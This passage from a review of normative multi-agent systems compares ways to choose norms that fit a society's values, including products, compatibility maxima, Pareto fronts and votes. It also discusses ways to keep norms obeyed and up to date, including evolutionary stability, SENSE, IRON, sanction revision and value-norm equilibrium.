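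Tax collection has a Shapley value of 0.00 in this system, which Montes and Sierra find surprising. The product rule can explain this. Without detection, taxes make honest agents more equal but leave the evaders rich, so equality is positive, fairness is strongly negative, and their product falls. With detection, the same taxes raise the product, and the two effects cancel out in the average.

### Raising the lowest score

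Montes and Sierra also measure how well several values get along under given norms. A set of values is compatible to degree d under a norm system Ω if

Algn(Ω, v) ≥ d, for every value v in the set

The highest such d is the lowest of the alignment scores. The compatibility-maximising norm system makes this lowest score as high as possible:

Ω‡ = arg max over Ω of min over v of Algn(Ω, v)

The rule protects the worst-served value, much as the egalitarian way of combining people's rankings protects the person who disagrees most. It requires no weights. Montes and Sierra defined compatibility in 2021 and searched for the norms that maximise it in 2022, again with the genetic algorithm. Their results for all four norm systems are:

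| Norm system | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality norms | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Fairness norms | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Product norms | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility norms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The norms optimised for fairness also do fairly well on equality, but those optimised for equality score negatively on fairness. Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness. However, the society starts with a fairness score of −0.59, and the equality norms raise it by 0.31. Compatibility measures only the final score, so a designer also needs the starting score to tell whether norms harm a value.

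The compatibility norms collect 4, 60, 74, 33 and 58% from the five wealth groups and redistribute 3, 37, 35, 16 and 9% of the revenue to them. They are the harshest of the four norm sets on evaders, with a detection rate of 45% and a fine of 85%. Yet a smaller share of evaders ends up in the poorest group than under the product norms, 87% against 94%. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, the society splits into two classes, one below 50 units of wealth and one above, and all the evaders end up in the poorer class.

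Moving from the product norms to the compatibility norms raises equality by 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14. Montes and Sierra concede that this is not much of an improvement. The trade looks poor because the rule counts only the lowest score, so any gain in that score justifies any drop in another score that stays above it.

Using the lower of the two grades as the aggregation function can select different norms than maximizing compatibility does, because compatibility compares averages over many simulations. Suppose that under one norm system, half the simulations end with grades of 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half with the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so the values are compatible to degree 0.5, even though every simulated society fails on one of them. A norm system that always produces grades of 0.4 for both values has a lower degree of compatibility, but a designer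 who will run the society only once may well prefer it. She would select it by taking the lower grade within each simulation.

The product and the lowest score depend on how the designer scales the grades. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the result of an aggregation function depends on the units of its inputs. Montes and Sierra keep all grades between −1 and 1 to make them comparable, but more than one formula fits that range. If the designer graded equality as 1 − GI instead of 1 − 2 · GI, the equality scores in the table would become 0.98, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.87. The product norms would then rank first by lowest score, with 0.86, and the compatibility norms would drop to third, with 0.74.

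### Collecting the best trade-offs

The designer can avoid choosing a formula in advance by finding the Pareto front, the set of norm systems that no other norm system dominates. One norm system dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Any norm system that improves on a member of the Pareto front for one value therefore does worse on another. None of the four norm systems in the table above dominates any of the others.

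Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ideal aggregation function is hard to define, but that it should at least increase whenever the grade for any value increases. If so, the norm system that maximizes it is on the Pareto front, whatever the function's exact form. The product rule doesn't meet even this condition when one grade is negative.

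They compute protocols for a simulated firefighter, where a protocol prescribes what to do in each of 400 possible situations. The values are professionalism, which favours safe procedure, and proximity, which here means responding to the needs of the people affected. One protocol has the firefighter assess the scene, put out the fire and only then evacuate the occupants. It scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. The protocol with the highest proximity score starts with evacuation, and scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity. The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols, and the fire department has to choose among them.

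*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) applies the idea to the tax model. It uses evolutionary algorithms that work like the genetic algorithm but score each candidate on every value separately. NSGA-II, for example, favours candidates that few others dominate and, among those, the ones in sparsely populated parts of the front. The population therefore spreads over many trade-offs instead of converging on one.

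One scenario uses only equality and fairness. The other adds three values, each belonging to one wealth group:

- The richest group wants as large a share of all wealth as possible.
- The fourth group wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund.
- The poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself.

Equality belongs to the government and fairness to the middle group, while the second-poorest group has no value. Riad and colleagues ran four algorithms 30 times on each scenario, for 500 generations per run. They compared the resulting fronts on two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a front and a worst-case point, so higher is better. IGD+ measures how far a front falls short of the best one known, so lower is better. The averages were:

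| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

With two values, NSGA-II did best, but its lead in hypervolume over SPEA2 and MOEA/DD was not statistically significant. MOMBI2 mostly found dominated norm systems. With five values, MOEA/DD did best, MOMBI2 came close in hypervolume, and NSGA-II did worst. A designer therefore can't assume that an algorithm that works well with few values will also work well with more.

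A norm system can be on the Pareto front and still be unacceptable. An earlier version of the paper by Riad and colleagues lists the norm system that best promotes the richest group's value. Under it, that group owns 99.9% of all wealth and the poorest group pays a tax of 98%. The equality score is −0.60, as expected when a fifth of the people own almost everything. No other norm system dominates this one, because none gives the rich more. Adding a value to the list can only protect such norm systems from elimination, so the designer has to decide which values to include.

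### Letting the agents vote

Designers still have to choose one norm system from the front. Riad and colleagues have the 200 simulated citizens vote, and the norm system with the most votes wins. Each citizen picks at random the norm she cares about most: taxes, redistribution, detection or fines. She then votes for the norm system with the highest number for that norm. For taxes and redistribution, she uses the number for her own wealth group.

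The citizens in this procedure vote on norms rather than on values or outcomes, and they always prefer higher numbers. Someone who cares most about taxes therefore votes for the highest tax on her own group. In the five-value scenario, the winning norms tax the poorest group at 71% and the other groups at 12% to 44%, although the poorest group's only goal was a low rate.

One of the norm systems that Riad and colleagues present as their best for two values scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness. They conclude that they did better than Montes and Sierra, but they compare results only for the two single-value systems. The two-value scores would also beat those of the compatibility norms on both values. But the printed norms break the model's rules. The detection rate is 92%, although the limit is 50%, and the groups' shares of the fund add up to 276%. The program may rescale the shares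 before it pays them out, but the detection rate alone makes evaders much easier to punish. The number of evaders also varied at random instead of staying at ten, so the comparison with Montes and Sierra can't show which method finds better norms.

### Four methods, four recommendations

The methods can disagree even when they choose from the same short list. Suppose a designer must pick one of the four norm systems that Montes and Sierra found, and asks 100 citizens to vote on the outcomes. Forty care only about equality, 35 only about fairness, and 25 judge by the product. Each citizen votes for their favourite.

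| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest product | Product norms |
| Highest lowest score | Compatibility norms |
| Most votes among non-dominated systems | Equality norms, with 40 votes |
| Fairness first, equality to break ties | Fairness norms |

The vote selects the norms that the other 60 citizens rank last. If the citizens instead compared the norm systems two at a time, the product norms would beat each of the others by at least 60 votes to 40. The selected norms therefore depend on the voting rule as well as the front it is applied to.

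A weighted sum would also usually select the product norms, which score highest when equality has between about 31% and 82% of the weight. The fairness norms score highest below that range, and the equality norms above it. The compatibility norms score highest only in a narrow range around 82 or 83%, which could be an effect of rounding in the printed scores.

The methods also require different judgements from the designer. To use a product or a weighted sum, she must decide how values trade off before she has seen what is achievable. Maximising compatibility requires no weights, but she must defend the claim that 0.74 for equality is as good as 0.74 for fairness. A Pareto search requires neither, and the front stays the same if she rescales a value. But she or the citizens must then choose from dozens of norm systems, and the front tends to grow as she adds values.

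### Where a strict ordering could enter

None of these methods uses the society's ranking of its values. Riad and colleagues explicitly give all values equal priority, and the lowest-score rule also treats them equally. Montes and Sierra mention that a ranking could supply weights for an aggregation function, but this would again let a high score on one value compensate for a low score on another.

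Strict priority between values is easier to handle with a Pareto front. The front always includes the norm system that does best on the first value, with the second used to break ties. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in effect choose this way when they pick the protocol with the most proximity as their example.

However, lexicographic priority works differently with measured scores than with counts of norms. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, so the second value has practically no influence. In the earlier version of their paper, Riad and colleagues report one norm system with an equality score of 0.999996 and a fairness score of 4.43, and another with scores of 0.999925 and 7. (Fairness should not exceed 1, so only the order of the fairness scores is informative.) A designer who strictly puts equality first must choose the first system, accepting lower fairness for a difference of 0.00007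 in equality.

She could treat small differences as ties, or set a floor for the first value and maximise the second above it. Sileno and Zurek describe an agent using similar minimum levels to decide when a value should override a norm. The choice of norms then depends heavily on the floor. Among Montes and Sierra's four norm systems, a floor of 0.60 for equality selects the fairness norms, 0.70 the product norms, 0.72 the compatibility norms and 0.75 the equality norms.

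The front helps her set the floor because it shows how much fairness is lost for each gain in equality. Moving from the fairness norms to the product norms raises equality by 0.11 and lowers fairness by 0.05. The next step, to the compatibility norms, raises equality by only 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14. The last step, to the equality norms, raises equality by 0.21 and lowers fairness by 1.02. A society that puts equality first might still stop at the product norms once it knows these trade-offs.

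## Whether the chosen norms will be obeyed and stay suitable

Choosing a norm system in advance relies on predictions about how fully people will obey it, who will belong to the society, what conditions they will live in, and what they will value.

Methods that select norms from a list don't forecast compliance. They treat a norm as supporting a value equally whether everyone obeys it or nobody does, which in effect assumes full obedience. Shoham and Tennenholtz could rely on that assumption because programmers would build the law into their robots. In their tax simulation, Montes and Sierra assume perfect enforcement for everyone but the evaders.

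Selection from a list also leaves out the population and its surroundings, except to the extent that the designer considers them when judging the norms. Simulations include both but hold them constant. Norms chosen this way can fail badly when conditions change, as they did when Niranjani and colleagues changed the multiplier in their public goods game. Every method also treats the society's values as fixed.

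### When breaking a norm pays better

An obligation can fit a society's values perfectly and still fail, because each person does better by ignoring it. Suppose the two walkers from the garbage example both find garbage in their way from time to time. Taking it to the bin costs the finder 1 point in lost time and gives the other walker 3 points, because the path is clear and nobody throws anything at her. If each walker starts with 1 point, the payoffs to the one choosing are:

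| Her choice | The other uses the bin | The other throws it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bin | 3 | 0 |
| Throw it aside | 4 | 1 |

If a share p of the population uses the bin, using it earns 3p on average, and throwing garbage aside earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Throwing it aside always earns 1 point more, even though everyone would be better off if everyone used the bin.

Evolutionary game theory studies which kinds of behaviour spread when people copy whatever does well. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a small group that does something else earns less and dies out. Using the bin is not evolutionarily stable. If 1% of people start throwing garbage aside, and each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff, the litterers are in the majority after 15 generations. Eventually everyone earns 1 point instead of 3.

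A sanction can make the obligation stable. If the town catches an offender with probability q and imposes a fine of s points, throwing garbage aside earns 1 + 3p − qs, so using the bin earns more whenever qs is greater than 1. A fine of 4 points is enough if the town catches 30% of offenders, because the average penalty is then 1.2. If it catches only 20%, the average penalty is 0.8 and people still gain by breaking the norm.

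The selection methods give a norm the same value score with or without the fine, so a designer has to choose the enforcement along with the norm and account for its drawbacks. Inspectors need salaries, and cameras may demote privacy.

### Letting norms spread in a simulated population

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, make stability the goal of the search. Their program, SENSE, works as follows:

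1. Simulate the society and watch for conflicts, such as collisions between cars.
2. Turn each new kind of conflict into a game. Its players are the agents involved, and its description is what each of them could see just before the conflict.
3. Write norms that prohibit the action that led to the conflict for none, some or all of the players, and distribute them evenly among the agents.
4. Simulate the society again and record how well agents do with each norm.
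5. Increase the share of agents that hold the more successful norms, and repeat from step 1 until each game has a single norm left.

In step 5, the new share of norm n is

F′(n) = F(n) · f(n) / Θ

where F(n) is its current share, f(n) is its fitness, meaning the average reward of agents that use it, and Θ is the average fitness of all the norms for that game. Agents obey whatever norm they hold but move over time to norms that pay better. Because one norm in every game prohibits nothing, SENSE also tests whether agents would rather have no rule.

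In the paper's example, two cars meet at a junction. Half of all cars have no rule, and the other half have a rule that the car on the right must stop. Cars without a rule have a fitness of 0.25 and cars with the rule have a fitness of 0.53, so 68% of cars have the rule in the next generation.

The car that stops at the junction can still be hit by the car behind. Stopping therefore works only if following cars also have a norm that makes them stop. SENSE handles such dependencies by evolving the norms for all games together.

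Morales and colleagues tested SENSE on two crossing roads on a 7 × 7 grid. A car earned 1 for driving on safely, 0.7 for stopping, 0.35 for having to accelerate and 0 for colliding. Over 1,000 runs, the program found 89 games and took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps each to settle. When one of two cars had to stop at the junction, about half the runs settled on giving way to the right and half on giving way to the left. Both norms are stable because a driver gains by doing what most others do.

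The result depended heavily on the drivers. In a second experiment, drivers approaching the junction preferred accelerating to stopping. This made stopping dangerous, and the population settled on norms that required one of the two cars to speed up and cross first.

A third experiment varied the reward for stopping safely:

| Reward for stopping | Rounds to settle | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
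| 0 | 278 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 185 to 269 | Up to 82% |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | About 54 | Up to 93% |
| 1 | 237 | 100% |

(The main experiment used the same rewards as the 0.7 case but reports that every run ended with norms that avoid collisions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Stable norms can be far from aligned, as two extreme cases show. Drivers who gain nothing by stopping settle on norms under which they crash, while drivers who don't mind stopping avoid every collision because they stay at the junction forever. SENSE finds norms that suit the agents' own goals, so in the garbage example it would settle on throwing garbage aside. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot yet serve a designer's goal that conflicts with the agents' goals, and they leave sanctions to future work.

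They also tested stability directly. In each of 100 runs, 100 cars started with a norm system that SENSE had found. In each of 400 rounds, the program picked ten cars and replaced a tenth of their norms at random. Every run ended with all the cars back on the original norms.

This is a mild test because only about one car in a hundred gets a random norm in each round of any one game, whereas about half the cars would have to switch before giving way to the other side became the better choice.

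The printed formula for fitness makes the test even easier to pass, because it multiplies a norm's reward by the norm's own share of the population. In the garbage example without a fine, the 1% who throw garbage aside would have a fitness of 0.01 × 3.97 = 0.04, against 0.99 × 2.97 = 2.94 for everyone else. They would almost vanish in one generation, so a plainly unstable obligation would pass. The program may use the standard formula, which leaves out the norm's share. The paper's claim that a single car can spread the norm of stopping at a blocked junction fits the standard formula better.

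### Learning norms from collisions

SENSE takes its method of finding conflicts from IRON, the on-line program mentioned earlier. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues developed IRON in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013) for a society that is already running. When two cars collide, IRON looks up what one of them could see a moment before, then issues a norm that obliges any car in that position to stop.

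IRON scores each norm on two measures, here with the weights from the experiments:

effectiveness = A / (A + 5B)

necessity = 2C / (2C + D)

A counts the times cars obeyed the norm without colliding, and B the times they obeyed it and collided. C counts the times they broke it and collided, and D the times they broke it without colliding. If cars obey a norm 20 times and collide twice, its effectiveness is 18/(18 + 10) = 0.64. If they break it ten times and collide four times, its necessity is 8/(8 + 6) = 0.57. IRON keeps a running average of both scores. It drops a norm if either average stays below about 0.2, and merges a group of specific norms into a general one if all their averages stay above about 0.6.

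Necessity depends entirely on violations. If nobody ever broke a norm, IRON would have no evidence about whether the society needed it.

In the experiments, cars ignored the norms in 30% of their decisions. In a typical run, the first collision came at tick 13, where a tick is the time a car takes to move one cell. IRON added its last new norm at tick 3,215 and made its last change at tick 3,349, which left four norms. After another 10,000 ticks without a change, it treated the norms as settled. All 100 runs settled, as did all runs with violation rates up to 50%. At violation rates above 80%, IRON could not find a lasting norm system.

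Morales and colleagues compared the four norms with traffic lights. A trip took 27 ticks on average under the norms and 46 under the lights, compared with an expected 19 without stops. But the lights were a crude off-line rule, since they let only one lane through at a time. Once IRON has found four good norms, a designer can also enact them in advance at another junction.

### Changing the fines

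Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), keep the rules fixed and revise only the sanctions. In their example, cars drive around a ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The city wants short trips and few halted cars.

Their program records whether the cars obey each norm and whether the city achieves its goals, separately for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely the city is to achieve its goals under given conditions and behaviour. If that probability is too low, the program looks for better fines.

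One of its six strategies calculates how far violations of a norm would have to change:

change = (target − current probability) / (probability when cars break the norm − probability when they obey it)

Suppose the city achieves its goals 50% of the time in heavy traffic and wants to reach 60%. It achieves them 30% of the time when cars break the speed limit and 70% of the time when they obey it. The violation rate must therefore change by 0.10/(0.30 − 0.70) = −0.25, from 50% to 25%.

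The program then uses an estimate of what drivers will pay to speed. If half will pay nothing and the other half up to €1, a fine of €1 deters the first half and a fine of €2 deters everyone. With violations at 50%, the program would try €2.

The program will also lower the fine for breaking the distance rule if trips go better when cars break it. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that full obedience doesn't guarantee that the city achieves its goals, because some norms do harm when everyone obeys them.

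This inference can mistake a correlation for a cause. Cars can speed only when the road ahead is clear, so speeding may correlate with short trips without causing them. The network accounts for traffic volume and obstacles, but only as two yes/no distinctions. A bad choice of fine will show up in later records, but only after real drivers have been subject to it.

Dell'Anna and colleagues report that the program needed few revisions to find the best fines in a traffic simulator. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes an earlier version for a single norm, which also settled faster than searches that used no such information. Guiding the search matters because the number of combinations grows quickly, from nine per traffic condition for two norms with three possible fines each to 248,832 for five norms with twelve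 possible fines each.

Although the method works on-line, it still needs an accurate estimate of the drivers' preferences, and it assumes that neither those preferences nor the mix of drivers will change.

### What each route costs

On-line learning produces a norm only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable when the harm is small and reversible, but it would be a poor way to regulate the three factories on the river, because the first conflict there kills the fish.

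Rare harms are also a problem, because a program that judges safety rules by recent accidents will tend to drop the ones that guard against unlikely disasters. One of IRON's four norms requires a car to stop when another car is directly ahead and driving in the same direction. Breaking it seldom causes a collision, so its necessity averaged only 0.33, against 0.73 to 0.90 for the others. At high violation rates, IRON repeatedly switches such precautionary norms off and on.

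The rules also become harder to predict. With violation rates below 50%, 100 runs of IRON at the same junction produced about 20 different norm systems. Within a run, cars have to keep learning new rules until the norm system stops changing. Programmers can't rely on such rules the way they could rely on Shoham and Tennenholtz's social law. People can also reasonably expect to know the fine for breaking a rule before they decide how to act.

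An on-line program can react only to what it can detect. IRON needs a function that recognises conflicts, and it assumes that their cause lies in the step just before. It would miss pollution that builds up over years, or a loss of dignity that the data do not record. SENSE has the same limitation, although it works off-line.

Off-line design avoids harming people during the search and lets everyone know the rules in advance, but the chosen norms can fail because of something the designer left out of the model. For example, using SENSE with careful drivers produces a norm that makes one car stop at the junction. If the real drivers behind that car don't brake, the norm will cause rear-end collisions until someone notices and solves the problem again.

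The choice therefore depends on how much harm an early mistake would do and how well the designer knows the society. Most evidence about the on-line approach comes from simulated traffic, where conflicts are obvious and cars have simple goals. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of how programs detect, synthesise and adapt norms, and found gaps in scalability, adaptability and real-world use.

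### Combining the two

A designer can fix some things in advance and leave others open. The simplest combination, also by Dell'Anna and colleagues, is *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (2018), in which a program switches among norms that somebody wrote beforehand. The main options are:

| Scheme | Fixed beforehand | Open to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching among prepared norms | The list of norms | Which norms apply | Tested in simulated traffic |
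| Revising sanctions | The rules and the range of fines | The fines | Tested in simulated traffic |
| Starting IRON with designed norms | The initial norms | All the norms | Suggested only |
| Rerunning the selection | The candidates and the method | The norm system, when inputs change | Untested |

The first two schemes limit what the program can change, so people know every rule they might face, or at least the highest fine. If the designer has checked each option against the society's values, the program cannot switch to one that she would reject. But it also cannot choose a good option that she left off the list.

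Morales and colleagues say in a footnote that IRON would also work with norms provided at design time. Starting with these norms could prevent many of the early collisions. But all their experiments start without norms, so they don't show whether IRON would keep a good set of designed norms or discard the precautionary ones.

Rerunning a selection usually takes little computing time. The harder part is knowing when the inputs have changed, and people bear a cost whenever the rules do. A designer could cap that cost with one more linear constraint:

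Σ (1 − xᵢ) + Σ xⱼ ≤ k

The first sum counts the norms already in force that she repeals, and the second counts the other candidates that she adds. The total number of changes cannot exceed k.

Capping the number of changes to a norm system at k can produce odd compromises. In the park example, the town bans entry at night and walking on the meadow. If residents come to prefer recreation to nature, the best norm system replaces the ban on walking with permissions for ball games and picnics, which requires three changes. With k = 2, the solver allows ball games or picnics but not both. With k = 1, it keeps the old rules.

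### Value-norm equilibrium

The on-line programs described here pursue goals such as fewer collisions and shorter trips, but none checks whether the norms still fit people's values. Ajmeri and colleagues observe that methods for revising norms often respond only to effectiveness or compliance. They propose aiming instead for value-norm equilibrium, in which a society's norms align with its members' values. The societies they consider consist of people and organisations, with artificial agents that act for them.

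Two processes would keep such a society near equilibrium: norm revision, in which the organisation changes its norms, and value reflection, in which members reconsider their priorities or become aware of ones they hadn't noticed. Either process could start when a measure of misalignment stays high for long enough. An example of misalignment is a vaccination requirement that remains in force after the pandemic has ended.

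This equilibrium differs from evolutionary stability. A norm that everyone thinks wrong can be stable because a heavy fine makes them all obey it, but it is not in value-norm equilibrium. Without a fine, the obligation to use the bin could be in equilibrium with the values of walkers who all care about civility, but it is unstable if they follow their own payoffs. Compliance rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures that show whether people obey out of conviction or fear. They also note that a society may function well slightly out of equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

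Deciding when to revise norms is also hard, because conditions, norms and values change at different speeds. If an organisation revises its norms too slowly, people stop trusting them, but if it follows every shift in opinion, people struggle to coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues want to find the tipping points at which changing values should trigger new norms, and those at which norms begin to change values.

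Because the proposal lets values change as well as norms, an organisation can improve its alignment score by persuading people to like the norms it already has. Off-line selection avoids this risk because the designer can improve alignment only by choosing better norms. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to stay involved in value reflection and keep their autonomy, but they don't say how a measure of misalignment would distinguish genuine reflection from pressure. They present the scheme as a research agenda and have not yet built or tested it.
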